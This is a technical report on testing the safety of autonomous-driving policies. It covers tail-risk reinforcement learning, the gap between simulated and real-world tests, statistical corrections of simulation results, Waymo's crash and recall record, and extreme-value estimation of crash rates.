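In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) trained driving policies for a simulated car that had to keep or change lanes on an empty road. They trained four variants against an adversary that could alter steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. They then slowed the steering response or changed the distance between the axles. Most of the variants left the road more often and earned less reward than a policy trained without disturbances.

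Only one variant improved safety, and its reward was slightly lower. It trained the driving policy and the adversary against each other's average past behaviour and rewarded the adversary for keeping its disturbances small. Ma and colleagues suggest that the other adversaries became too strong for the driving policy to recover from.

Ma and colleagues also tested the policies under random disturbances from a Pareto distribution, raising its shape parameter from 1 to 10. This makes the tail lighter, although they describe it as making the tail heavier. The share of disturbances more than twice the minimum size falls from half when the parameter is 1 to 0.1% when it is 10. The ordinary policy's reward fell fastest as the parameter approached 10, where the disturbances were nearly constant in size. The test therefore doesn't show that adversarial training protects against rare, extreme disturbances.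 The best variant never left the road in this test, but the ordinary policy was almost as safe.

### Policies that stop merging

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) gives the most detailed driving results. It trains a policy to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway. The policy controls only the car's acceleration and takes α as an input, so a user can make it more or less cautious. After training, the paper tests the policy with other cars that are faster than in training, more numerous, or both. The table gives the range of results over six such changes, with 100 runs for each. DDPG and D4PG are algorithms that maximise average reward.

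| Policy | Left turns ending in a collision (%) | Merges ending in a collision (%) | Merges completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0 | 0–1 | 1–7 |
| α = 0.3 | 0 | 0–1 | 43–57 |
| α = 0.6 | 0–3 | 0–2 | 70–94 |
| α = 1.0 | 15–26 | 8–18 | 76–92 |
| DDPG | 6–20 | 1–5 | 95–99 |
| D4PG | 1–5 | 8–14 | 86–92 |

The cautious settings completed every left turn without a collision. In the merge, the most cautious policy avoided collisions mostly by not merging. It had completed every merge under the training conditions, so the shift caused this behavior. Tang and colleagues describe the success rate as high, but their table shows that it was not high for the merge.

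The reward helps explain the timidity. A collision scores −50 points, and a car that never merges scores zero. Suppose an attempt to merge ends in a collision 1% of the time and earns 20 points otherwise. The average reward is 19.3, so a policy trained on the average should merge. The worst 2% of attempts, half of them collisions and half successes, average −15, so a policy trained on that tail should wait. Heavier penalties have a similar effect. When Tang and colleagues tried a collision penalty of 1,000 points, the policies often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

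Their values of α may also be misleading. The method computes CVaR by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average reward. The paper gives this multiple as $\phi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$, where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution, but it should be $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))/\alpha$. At α = 0.02, the printed formula gives 0.79 instead of 2.42. If the software used the printed formula, the most cautious policy was trained on the worst 51% of outcomes, not the worst 2%.

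Tang and colleagues also transferred the policy to CARLA without retraining it. At α = 0.2 it crashed in none of 100 left turns and in 2% of merges, compared with 42% and 24% at α = 1.0. This is encouraging because a different simulator is close to an unforeseen shift. But the CARLA results don't include DDPG or D4PG, and the policy at α = 1.0 is a weak stand-in for one trained on the average, since it crashed in 15% of left turns even under the training conditions, where DDPG had no collisions.

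In other experiments too, excessive caution could stop a robot from doing its job. In Stachowicz and Levine's tests with a simulated running robot, WCSAC failed 14 times and SAC failed 152 times, but the robot barely moved under WCSAC's final policy. Their own method, RACER, lost much of its speed when trained on the worst 5% of outcomes or less, but training on about the worst 10% made it faster and safer than training on the average.

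### A motorway that changes in steps

Road conditions often change gradually. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation*, Toadere (2025) tested agents on a simulated motorway as its conditions moved step by step away from those in training. DQN learns the average reward of each action. QR-DQN learns 50 points on the distribution of each action's rewards but still chooses the action with the highest average. Toadere's two risk-averse versions of QR-DQN average only the lowest 10% or 40% of these points.

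The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, averaged over five training runs.

| Agent | Three lanes, as trained | Four lanes | Six lanes | Aggressive drivers | 50% denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 20.4 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 24.5 | 81.4 |
| QR-DQN | 15.4 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 25.0 | 86.8 |
| Lowest 10% | 5.7 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 13.0 | 84.6 |
| Lowest 40% | 8.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 20.1 | 83.9 |

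Using the lowest 10% reduced QR-DQN's collisions by almost two thirds under the training conditions and by almost half among aggressive drivers. In denser traffic the benefit nearly disappeared, and plain DQN had the fewest collisions. With six lanes, the most cautious agent crashed slightly more often than ordinary QR-DQN. These tests covered a few separate changes rather than a steady drift, but they show that an advantage under one change can vanish under another.

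### Training on a score and testing with it

When tail training works, that doesn't show that a tail score is the better test. The training may help simply because it gives a policy more practice in difficult situations, whereas a test only ranks policies that already exist. With ADV-0, for example, adversarial training helped, but adversarial tests added almost nothing to the ranking from ordinary traffic. A policy can also do well under a shift without any tail objective, as CaRL did in new cities.

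Training on a score can also make the score less useful as a test, just as retraining on found failures does. A policy may learn to avoid the worst runs in one simulator through habits that work only there, such as waiting for a gap in traffic that always comes. Its CVaR in that simulator would then understate how badly its worst runs go elsewhere.

Toadere's thesis reports both the collision rate and the average reward under the training conditions, which allows a small check of the two kinds of score. The table shows the rank correlation, calculated for this report, between the four agents' ranking on each score and their ranking by collision rate after each change.

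| Change | Collision rate as trained | Average reward as trained |
|---|---|---|
| Four lanes | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Six lanes | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Aggressive drivers | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 50% denser traffic | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The average reward predicted the order of collision rates better after three of the four changes, even though risk-averse choices had reduced collisions in most of the tests. With only four agents, this could easily be chance. The two risk-averse agents' average rewards differ by 0.3 points, about the size of the standard errors, and if those two rewards were swapped, both scores would have the same correlations.

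## How far a simulator can be trusted about rare failures

A tail score computed in a simulator describes rare failures in that simulator. Whether the same failures occur on the road depends on conditions that developers have seldom recorded. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. It distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses a failure that the real car would have, from false alarms, when a simulator produces failures that don't happen in reality. Only 34 of the studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions, while 107 compared sensor data or perception results.

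### Why a good average can hide a bad tail

Developers tune simulators to match recorded driving, which is almost entirely uneventful. At a human crash rate of about two per million miles, 100,000 recorded miles would contain 0.2 crashes on average. A team can therefore get typical speeds and gaps between vehicles right without learning how crashes begin.

Traffic models can understate or overstate how often a policy fails. If simulated drivers always brake in time, a policy that cuts in too closely never causes a collision. Replayed traffic never gives way, so it produces collisions that real drivers would have avoided. The two errors may cancel out in the average.

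Simplified tyre physics also goes unnoticed in gentle driving. Taking a 40-metre-radius bend at 15 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of 5.6 m/s². Tyres can supply that on dry asphalt but not on packed snow, whereas a simulated car whose tyres cannot slip takes the bend on both.

For sensors, *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) describes a comparison in which the edges, textures, colour and contrast of simulated and real images overlapped sufficiently. Such a comparison could easily miss glare that hides a pedestrian for one second. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may not change a car's behaviour, while a small timing error can change the result when the car only just stops in time.

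### Driver models with heavier tails

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, show how much a simulated crash rate depends on assumptions about rare behaviour. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and the standard deviation of that prediction. They then divided each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation to get a "residual" $s$. Many traffic models assume that residuals follow a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues instead fitted a shifted power law to data from the United States, Europe and China:

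$$P(|s|>x)=\left(1+\frac{x}{a}\right)^{-1/|k|}$$

Here $a$ sets the scale, and a larger $|k|$ makes extreme residuals more common.

With normally distributed residuals, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, while real drivers would have had about 70 over that distance. With power-law residuals, simulated human drivers had 3.1 crashes per million miles, close to the real rate of about two. Simulated automated vehicles had 1.3 crashes per million miles with power-law residuals, compared with a reference range of 0.6 to 1.0.

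The agreement is less precise than it looks because, judging by the reported significance test, the figure of 3.1 seems to rest on about four crashes in 1.3 million miles. That count is compatible with any rate from 0.9 to 8 per million miles. Chen and colleagues also assume that the residuals have the same distribution in every traffic situation, so a simulator built this way could match the overall crash rate but produce the wrong kinds of crash.

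They also report that the normal distribution understates the frequency of residuals beyond five standard deviations by a factor of more than 10,000. Much of that gap is probably because the network's predicted standard deviations are too small. With $a$ at 5 and $|k|$ at its average of about 0.21, the fitted power law has a standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 1. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation would put 2.3% of residuals beyond 5, compared with 3.7% under the power law. The difference is much larger beyond 15, where the normal distribution would put about 1 in 100 billion residuals and the power law about 1 in 700.

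### Replaying simulated cases on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared a real car with its simulated counterpart. The car ran Apollo, an open-source automated driving system, on a Californian test track and in a detailed digital copy of the track. In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Of the 1,294 variations the team simulated, about 2% were unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

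The team then repeated seven of these cases on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in the simulator | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Track runs with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 | 100% |

Of the 15 runs of safe cases, 14 stayed safe. One of the five unsafe runs in the first row was a collision. The simulator helped to find dangerous cases, since if the runs were independent, an uninformative simulator would produce a split this favourable less than 1% of the time.

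But 93.3% is not reassuring when failures are rare. If one in 15 of all the cases that passed in simulation were unsafe on the track, almost 8% of all cases would be unsafe instead of 2%, and most of the unsafe ones would have passed in simulation. The real share is probably lower, because the team chose passing cases close to unsafe ones. Still, with 15 runs, the 95% upper limit on the share of unsafe runs is 28%.

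Among the safe cases, the simulated safety margin poorly predicted the margin on the track. In one of them, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. The rank correlation between the simulated distance and the average distance on the track, calculated here from the published results, is 0.57 across all seven cases but −0.2 among the five safe ones.

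Fremont and colleagues also re-simulated four of the track runs using the pedestrian's actual timing. They measured the deviation between real and simulated paths on a scale that counts one metre and one second as equal. The average deviation was about 1, but the largest deviation in each run was between 5 and 11. One possible cause is that the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope imprecisely.

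### A model car and a second simulator

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Gap!*, using a one-sixteenth-scale car and its digital copy. They tested three steering networks under 95 image distortions each, including blur, fog and noise. Failures were equally severe in both environments in 58% of the 285 settings, worse on the real car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

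In model-car tests by Stocco and colleagues, 25 of the 86 settings that the networks passed in simulation led to failures on the real car, and in 21 of those the car left the track and couldn't recover. About nine in ten of the settings that failed in simulation also failed in reality. Fremont and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with safe results in simulation holding in reality more often than unsafe ones. Predicted failures were probably right more often in the model-car tests because the real car failed on about 70% of laps. These shares can't be applied to tests in which failures are much rarer. Stocco and colleagues also trained separate networks on real and simulated images, so the simulator may not account for the whole difference between simulated and real results.

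The simulator also produced false alarms. When Stocco and colleagues altered images to mislead the networks, failures were worse in simulation than on the real car in 16 of 36 settings, and the reverse never occurred.

The most useful result for planning tests is that real tests of only half the settings that passed in simulation, those with the highest network uncertainty, would have found 21 of the 25 hidden failures.

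Checking a simulator's results against a second simulator is cheaper than checking them on a track, but less reliable. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) reproduced critical scenarios for a driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The only consistent finding was that the system probably became unsafe above 72 km/h. Other results differed between the simulators, possibly because of their vehicle dynamics or sensor models. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but two simulators can agree and both be wrong if they leave out the same thing.

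### Correcting a simulated average with real runs

Instead of trusting a simulator or rejecting it, an analyst can measure its average error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference (PPI). The analyst draws $n$ scenarios at random from the conditions of interest and runs each one both in reality, with result $F_i$, and in simulation, with result $G_i$. The analyst then simulates $k$ further scenarios, with results $G'_j$, and adds the average error from the pairs to the simulated average:

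$$\hat\mu_{\text{PPI}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-G_i)$$

If the extra simulated runs have an average cost of 2.0, and the paired runs average 2.6 in reality and 2.1 in simulation, the corrected estimate is 2.0 + (2.6 − 2.1) = 2.5. This estimate is right on average even if the simulator is biased, but it is more precise than the real runs alone only if the paired differences vary less than the real results do.

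Badithela and colleagues tested their method on robot arms, not cars. With 60 paired trials, it saved 20% to 25% of real trials when the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.59 or 0.72. It saved none when the correlation was about zero.

*Sim2Val* uses control variates, which multiply the simulated results by a coefficient β. In Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, the estimate is

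$$\hat\mu_{\text{CV}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j$$

With β at 1, this is the PPI formula above. The best β reduces the variance of the estimate to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right)$$

where ρ is the correlation between paired results. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9%.

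Real and simulated runs can't always be paired. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a neural network to predict the result of a run from a description of the scenario. Its training data can come from other countries, simulators or older policies. The network's predictions replace $G$ in the formula, and real runs outside its training data supply the correction. The scenarios used in the estimate must still come from the conditions in which the policy will drive.

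The table shows the driving results. The last column gives the number of runs that plain averaging would need for the same variance.

| Test | Quantity averaged | Runs used | Reduction in variance | Equivalent plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim2Val, intersections | Closest distance to another vehicle | 138 | 82.9% | 807 |
| Sim2Val, curved roads | Closest distance to another vehicle | 75 | 69.5% | 246 |
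| X4Val, US policy in Germany | Error in planned position after 3 seconds | varied | 15–20% | 18–25% more |
| X4Val, latest of six policies | Closed-loop score | 200 | 38.4% | 325 |

The Sim2Val results are impressive and come from real drives. The simulator reconstructed the same scenes and used the same policy, which helps explain the correlations above 0.9. The X4Val results don't show the same saving in road tests. In the German case, the quantity is planning error against recorded drives, and in the last row, closed-loop simulation is used in place of real driving.

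Sim2Val gained much less with a four-legged robot, for which the correlation was 0.07. A learned correction reduced the variance by 6%, equivalent to adding about 13 runs to 200. Luo and colleagues reported a benefit equivalent to 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the paired runs used to train the correction.

### When the paired runs contain no crash

These savings apply to averages of quantities that every run provides, but few runs contain a crash. Suppose a policy crashes in 1 of 10,000 real runs, and the simulator reproduces half of these crashes and adds no false ones, so the simulated crash rate is 1 in 20,000. Suppose also that a team makes 200 paired runs and as many simulated runs as it likes.

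The pairs have a 99% chance of including no crash that the simulator missed. In that case every difference is zero, and PPI returns the simulator's rate, which is half the true rate. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single missed crash adds 1/200 to the estimate and makes it about 50 times too high. Importance sampling had the same weakness in the lorry example.

With control variates, the analyst normally estimates β from the pairs. There is a 98% chance that no pair contains a real crash. If so, the estimates of β and the crash rate are both zero, and an error bar based on the observed spread would be close to zero. Badithela and colleagues warn that control-variate intervals can miss the true value too often for this kind of reason. Their own intervals are valid for any number of runs, so they must be wide. After 200 pairs without a disagreement, the simulator could still be missing crashes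 in up to 1.5% of runs.

Running more simulations cannot measure the crashes that the simulator misses. In this example, the correlation between real and simulated crashes is 0.71, so even unlimited simulation only halves the number of real runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 10%, from a million to 500,000.

Reweighting the real runs cannot make up for a lack of crashes among them. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Chen, Mahboob and Weng) gives more weight to real results when a varied set of simulators seems to predict them well. Its estimate is a weighted average of real results, so without a real crash the estimated crash rate is zero whatever the weights. CVaR has a similar problem, since at the 1% level it would depend on only two of the 200 paired runs. Both Sim2Val and X4Val leave tail measures to future work.

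### Near misses and other severity proxies

The analyst could instead compare a more common sign of danger than crashes, such as a short time to collision or hard braking. Suppose one run in 20 is a near miss and one near miss in 500 ends in a crash, which again gives one crash in 10,000 runs. The 200 paired runs would contain about ten near misses, enough for a rough check of the simulator. The analyst could also compare how often the time to collision falls below three, two and one seconds. If simulation and reality agree at each threshold, it is more plausible that they agree a little further into the tail.

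If one in 500 near misses ends in a crash, we can learn almost nothing about that rate from ten near misses. If a wet road raises the rate to one in 50, crashes become ten times as common while the number of near misses stays the same.

Some crashes, such as those into Fail2Drive's painted walls, also happen without earlier near misses. In the collision on Fremont and colleagues' track, the system failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Failures like this depend on perception, and the distances a car keeps in ordinary runs may not reveal them.

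Proxies that are easier to predict may be less closely related to crashes. When Luo and colleagues used open-loop nuPlan tests to predict closed-loop results, the correlation was 0.79 for average displacement near long vehicles but 0.43 for how often time to collision fell below one second at intersections. The scenarios differ, so the gap may not be due to the metrics alone.

The definition of a proxy also matters. Fremont and colleagues measured distance from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper and 0.95 metres from the side. A reading of 2.4 metres could therefore mean that a pedestrian was 0.3 metres in front of the bumper or 1.45 metres from the side.

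Near misses are well suited to exposing simulator errors and policy faults. A team can use them to estimate a crash rate only if it also has evidence of how often near misses become crashes for the policy and conditions being tested.

### What evidence a claim about the tail needs

UN guidelines cover the credibility of virtual test tools in general, but a claim such as "fewer than one crash in 10,000 runs in city rain" needs more specific support. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for paired simulated and real tests that use the same driving system, scenarios and pass rule. They want all four combinations of passing and failing reported, and routine cases kept separate from those close to the limit. A single agreement rate isn't enough because, if crashes are rare, a simulator that never predicts one will still match reality almost every time.

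The team should randomly select some track tests from the cases that passed in simulation, since only those can reveal failures the simulator missed. It should also repeat each track test, because results can vary between runs. In one of Fremont and colleagues' cases, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs.

The team should check each part of the simulator under extreme conditions, such as braking at the limit of grip and cameras facing low sun. It should test the driver model against crashes and near misses that it didn't use for tuning. Where the data can't settle an assumption, the team should compute the tail score under each plausible alternative, as Chen and colleagues' two driver models illustrate. The checks must also cover every policy in a comparison, because a simulator with poor tyre physics favours the one that brakes latest.

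Track tests can show that few simulated passes are unsafe in reality, but the number of runs required limits how low a rate they can establish. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that at most 1% of simulated passes are unsafe takes about 300 randomly chosen track runs without a failure. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up one scenario, then another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 300 runs would take six full days of driving. Showing that at most one in 10,000 is unsafe would take 30,000 runs, or 600 days.

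## What road miles and incidents reveal

Public roads provide far more driving than a test track, but deaths are so rare that even a large fleet needs years to measure their rate. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated the miles required in *Driving to Safety*, before any company ran a large driverless service. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million vehicle miles. By the $3/n$ rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating a rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

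Fleets are now much larger. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver in four cities by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo reported 262.7 million miles in the same cities by June 2026, and another 8.6 million in Atlanta. At the pace between those two dates, the four-city fleet would drive 275 million miles in about a year and a half, but 8.8 billion would take 48 years.

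### What is still unknown about deaths

Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, so it doesn't report them separately. Its category "serious injury or worse" includes deaths, and its published percentages imply about three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, so between zero and three were fatal. The 95% upper limit on the fatal crash rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles if none were fatal and 2.9 if three were.

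*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US traffic death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At best, Waymo's record shows a rate no higher than that of human drivers. The comparison is rough because the national figure counts deaths on all roads, while Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes on surface streets, not freeways.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the simulator and on crashes that humans caused, so they can't reveal a kind of fatal crash that only an automated car would have.

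### Waymo's crash rate

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to the US regulator with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same counties. The benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

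| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals, calculated for this report, account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the human benchmark. Without the benchmark's correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The serious-injury figure is more sensitive to missing data. Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, and two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

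The benefit also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes was much smaller, from an expected 169 to 88. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment compared with an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

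Earlier versions of this comparison appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in vehicle-to-vehicle crashes at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* itself compares the mix of crash types across all companies. That method can't measure crash rates, but its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction.

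### Independent results and criticism

Waymo's staff produced much of this evidence, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, studied reported crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which of them a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

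The results differed widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Waymo's own data now show injury crash rates 90% lower in San Francisco and 84% lower in Austin. The two sets cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict. Waymo argues that a fair benchmark must also reflect the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time, because human crash rates are higher there.

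IIHS is more critical of the federal data than of Waymo. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports, and companies don't have to disclose their mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS concludes that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low bar, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that mileage data for sober drivers don't exist. Insurance claims partly address the objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of the newest cars and 92% fewer than all drivers.

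### Updates and new cities

The policy changed over the 271.3 million miles. At the pace of early 2026, a software release in use for two months covers about 30 million miles. If nobody died in that time, the upper limit on the release's death rate would be 10 per 100 million miles, at least seven times the human rate. If the release doubled the rate of injury crashes, the pooled rate would rise by only about 11%, but those two months alone would include about 40 injury crashes instead of 20. Analysts can therefore use common outcomes to detect a bad release if they separate the data by release.

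Waymo defends pooling data across releases by arguing that smaller samples give less certain results and that researchers routinely combine versions of other safety technologies. It assesses each new release through a separate safety process before deployment. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how the service has affected safety so far, but a pooled rate can't establish that the latest release is as safe as earlier ones.

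Mileage in a new city is also too low at first to show whether the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, which its website presents as a 100% reduction. At the human rate, that distance would produce only 1.9 such crashes on average, with a 15% chance of none. The upper limit on Waymo's rate in Atlanta is 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. Trusting the service there therefore means assuming that its record in Phoenix and San Francisco carries over. None of its main cities has much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about winter roads.

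### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Traffic must stop for a US school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm extends, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a bus displaying these signals, then drove around the front of it and down its left side while students were getting off on the right. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that earlier incidents of this kind were likely (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop sign were not visible to the car, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

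Waymo later traced a fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus and make it drive on. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet.

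In Austin, the school district recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district complained that five of them came after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road. Waymo didn't finish installing the main fix until 17 November, so the five cases don't show that the fix had failed. But Waymo linked only 12 citations to this fault, so other faults may also have contributed to the 19 violations.

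The district asked Waymo to suspend its service while students were travelling. Waymo refused because it believed the fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo also cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries.

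That rate could hardly have revealed the fault. Waymo reported no collisions caused by the fault, so the incidents added nothing to the crash count. Even if a car had injured one student, pedestrian injury crashes would have risen from 7 to 8, and the reduction relative to human drivers would have fallen from about 93% to 91%. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally. Calculating it would require counting every encounter with a stopped school bus, and summer driving would include very few.

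### Incidents after the fix

By mid-January 2026 the Austin total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One of the new cases had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the driving policy alone would not have found the Waymo failure, because the policy had stopped correctly.

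On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the December remedy was adequate and what caused the later violations. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

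Opening a query doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. The agency also keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. The period after the fix contained roughly four times as many school weeks as the period when the fault was widespread, and the fleet was driving more miles each week. Most incidents could therefore have occurred after the fix even if the rate per mile had dropped sharply. The later incidents do show that the update didn't end the violations.

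Something similar happened in freeway work zones. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Its cars had 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or an injury. California nevertheless barred the cars from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 vehicles and has stopped freeway trips everywhere for now. Its published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it would have excluded these incidents even if they had ended in crashes.

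### Estimating crash rates from near misses

Instead of waiting for crashes, a developer can try to extrapolate from near misses. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, provides two ways to do this. Both start with a measure of danger that has a known value at a collision, such as time to collision, which falls to zero.

With block maxima, the analyst divides the driving into equal blocks, such as hours, and keeps only the most dangerous moment in each. If danger $X$ is the negative of time to collision, a crash occurs at $X=0$. For large blocks, the maxima approximately follow a generalised extreme value distribution:

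$$G(x)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

The analyst fits the location μ, the scale σ and the shape ξ. The estimated chance of a crash in a block is $1-G(0)$. This approach discards information when one hour contains several near misses.

With threshold excesses, the analyst keeps every encounter beyond some level of danger, counting each encounter once. Suppose the threshold is a time to collision of two seconds, and let $y$ be how far below two seconds the time falls. Above a high enough threshold, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with a scale σ of its own:

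$$P(Y>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

A crash occurs when $y$ reaches 2, so the estimated crash rate is the rate of near misses times $P(Y>2)$. If the threshold is too mild, ordinary driving distorts the fit, and if it is too strict, too few encounters remain.

Suppose a car has one near miss per 1,000 miles and σ is 0.25 seconds. The shape ξ controls how quickly the tail thins out, and small changes in it have enormous effects:

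| Shape ξ | Share of near misses that end in a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 360 | 2.8 |

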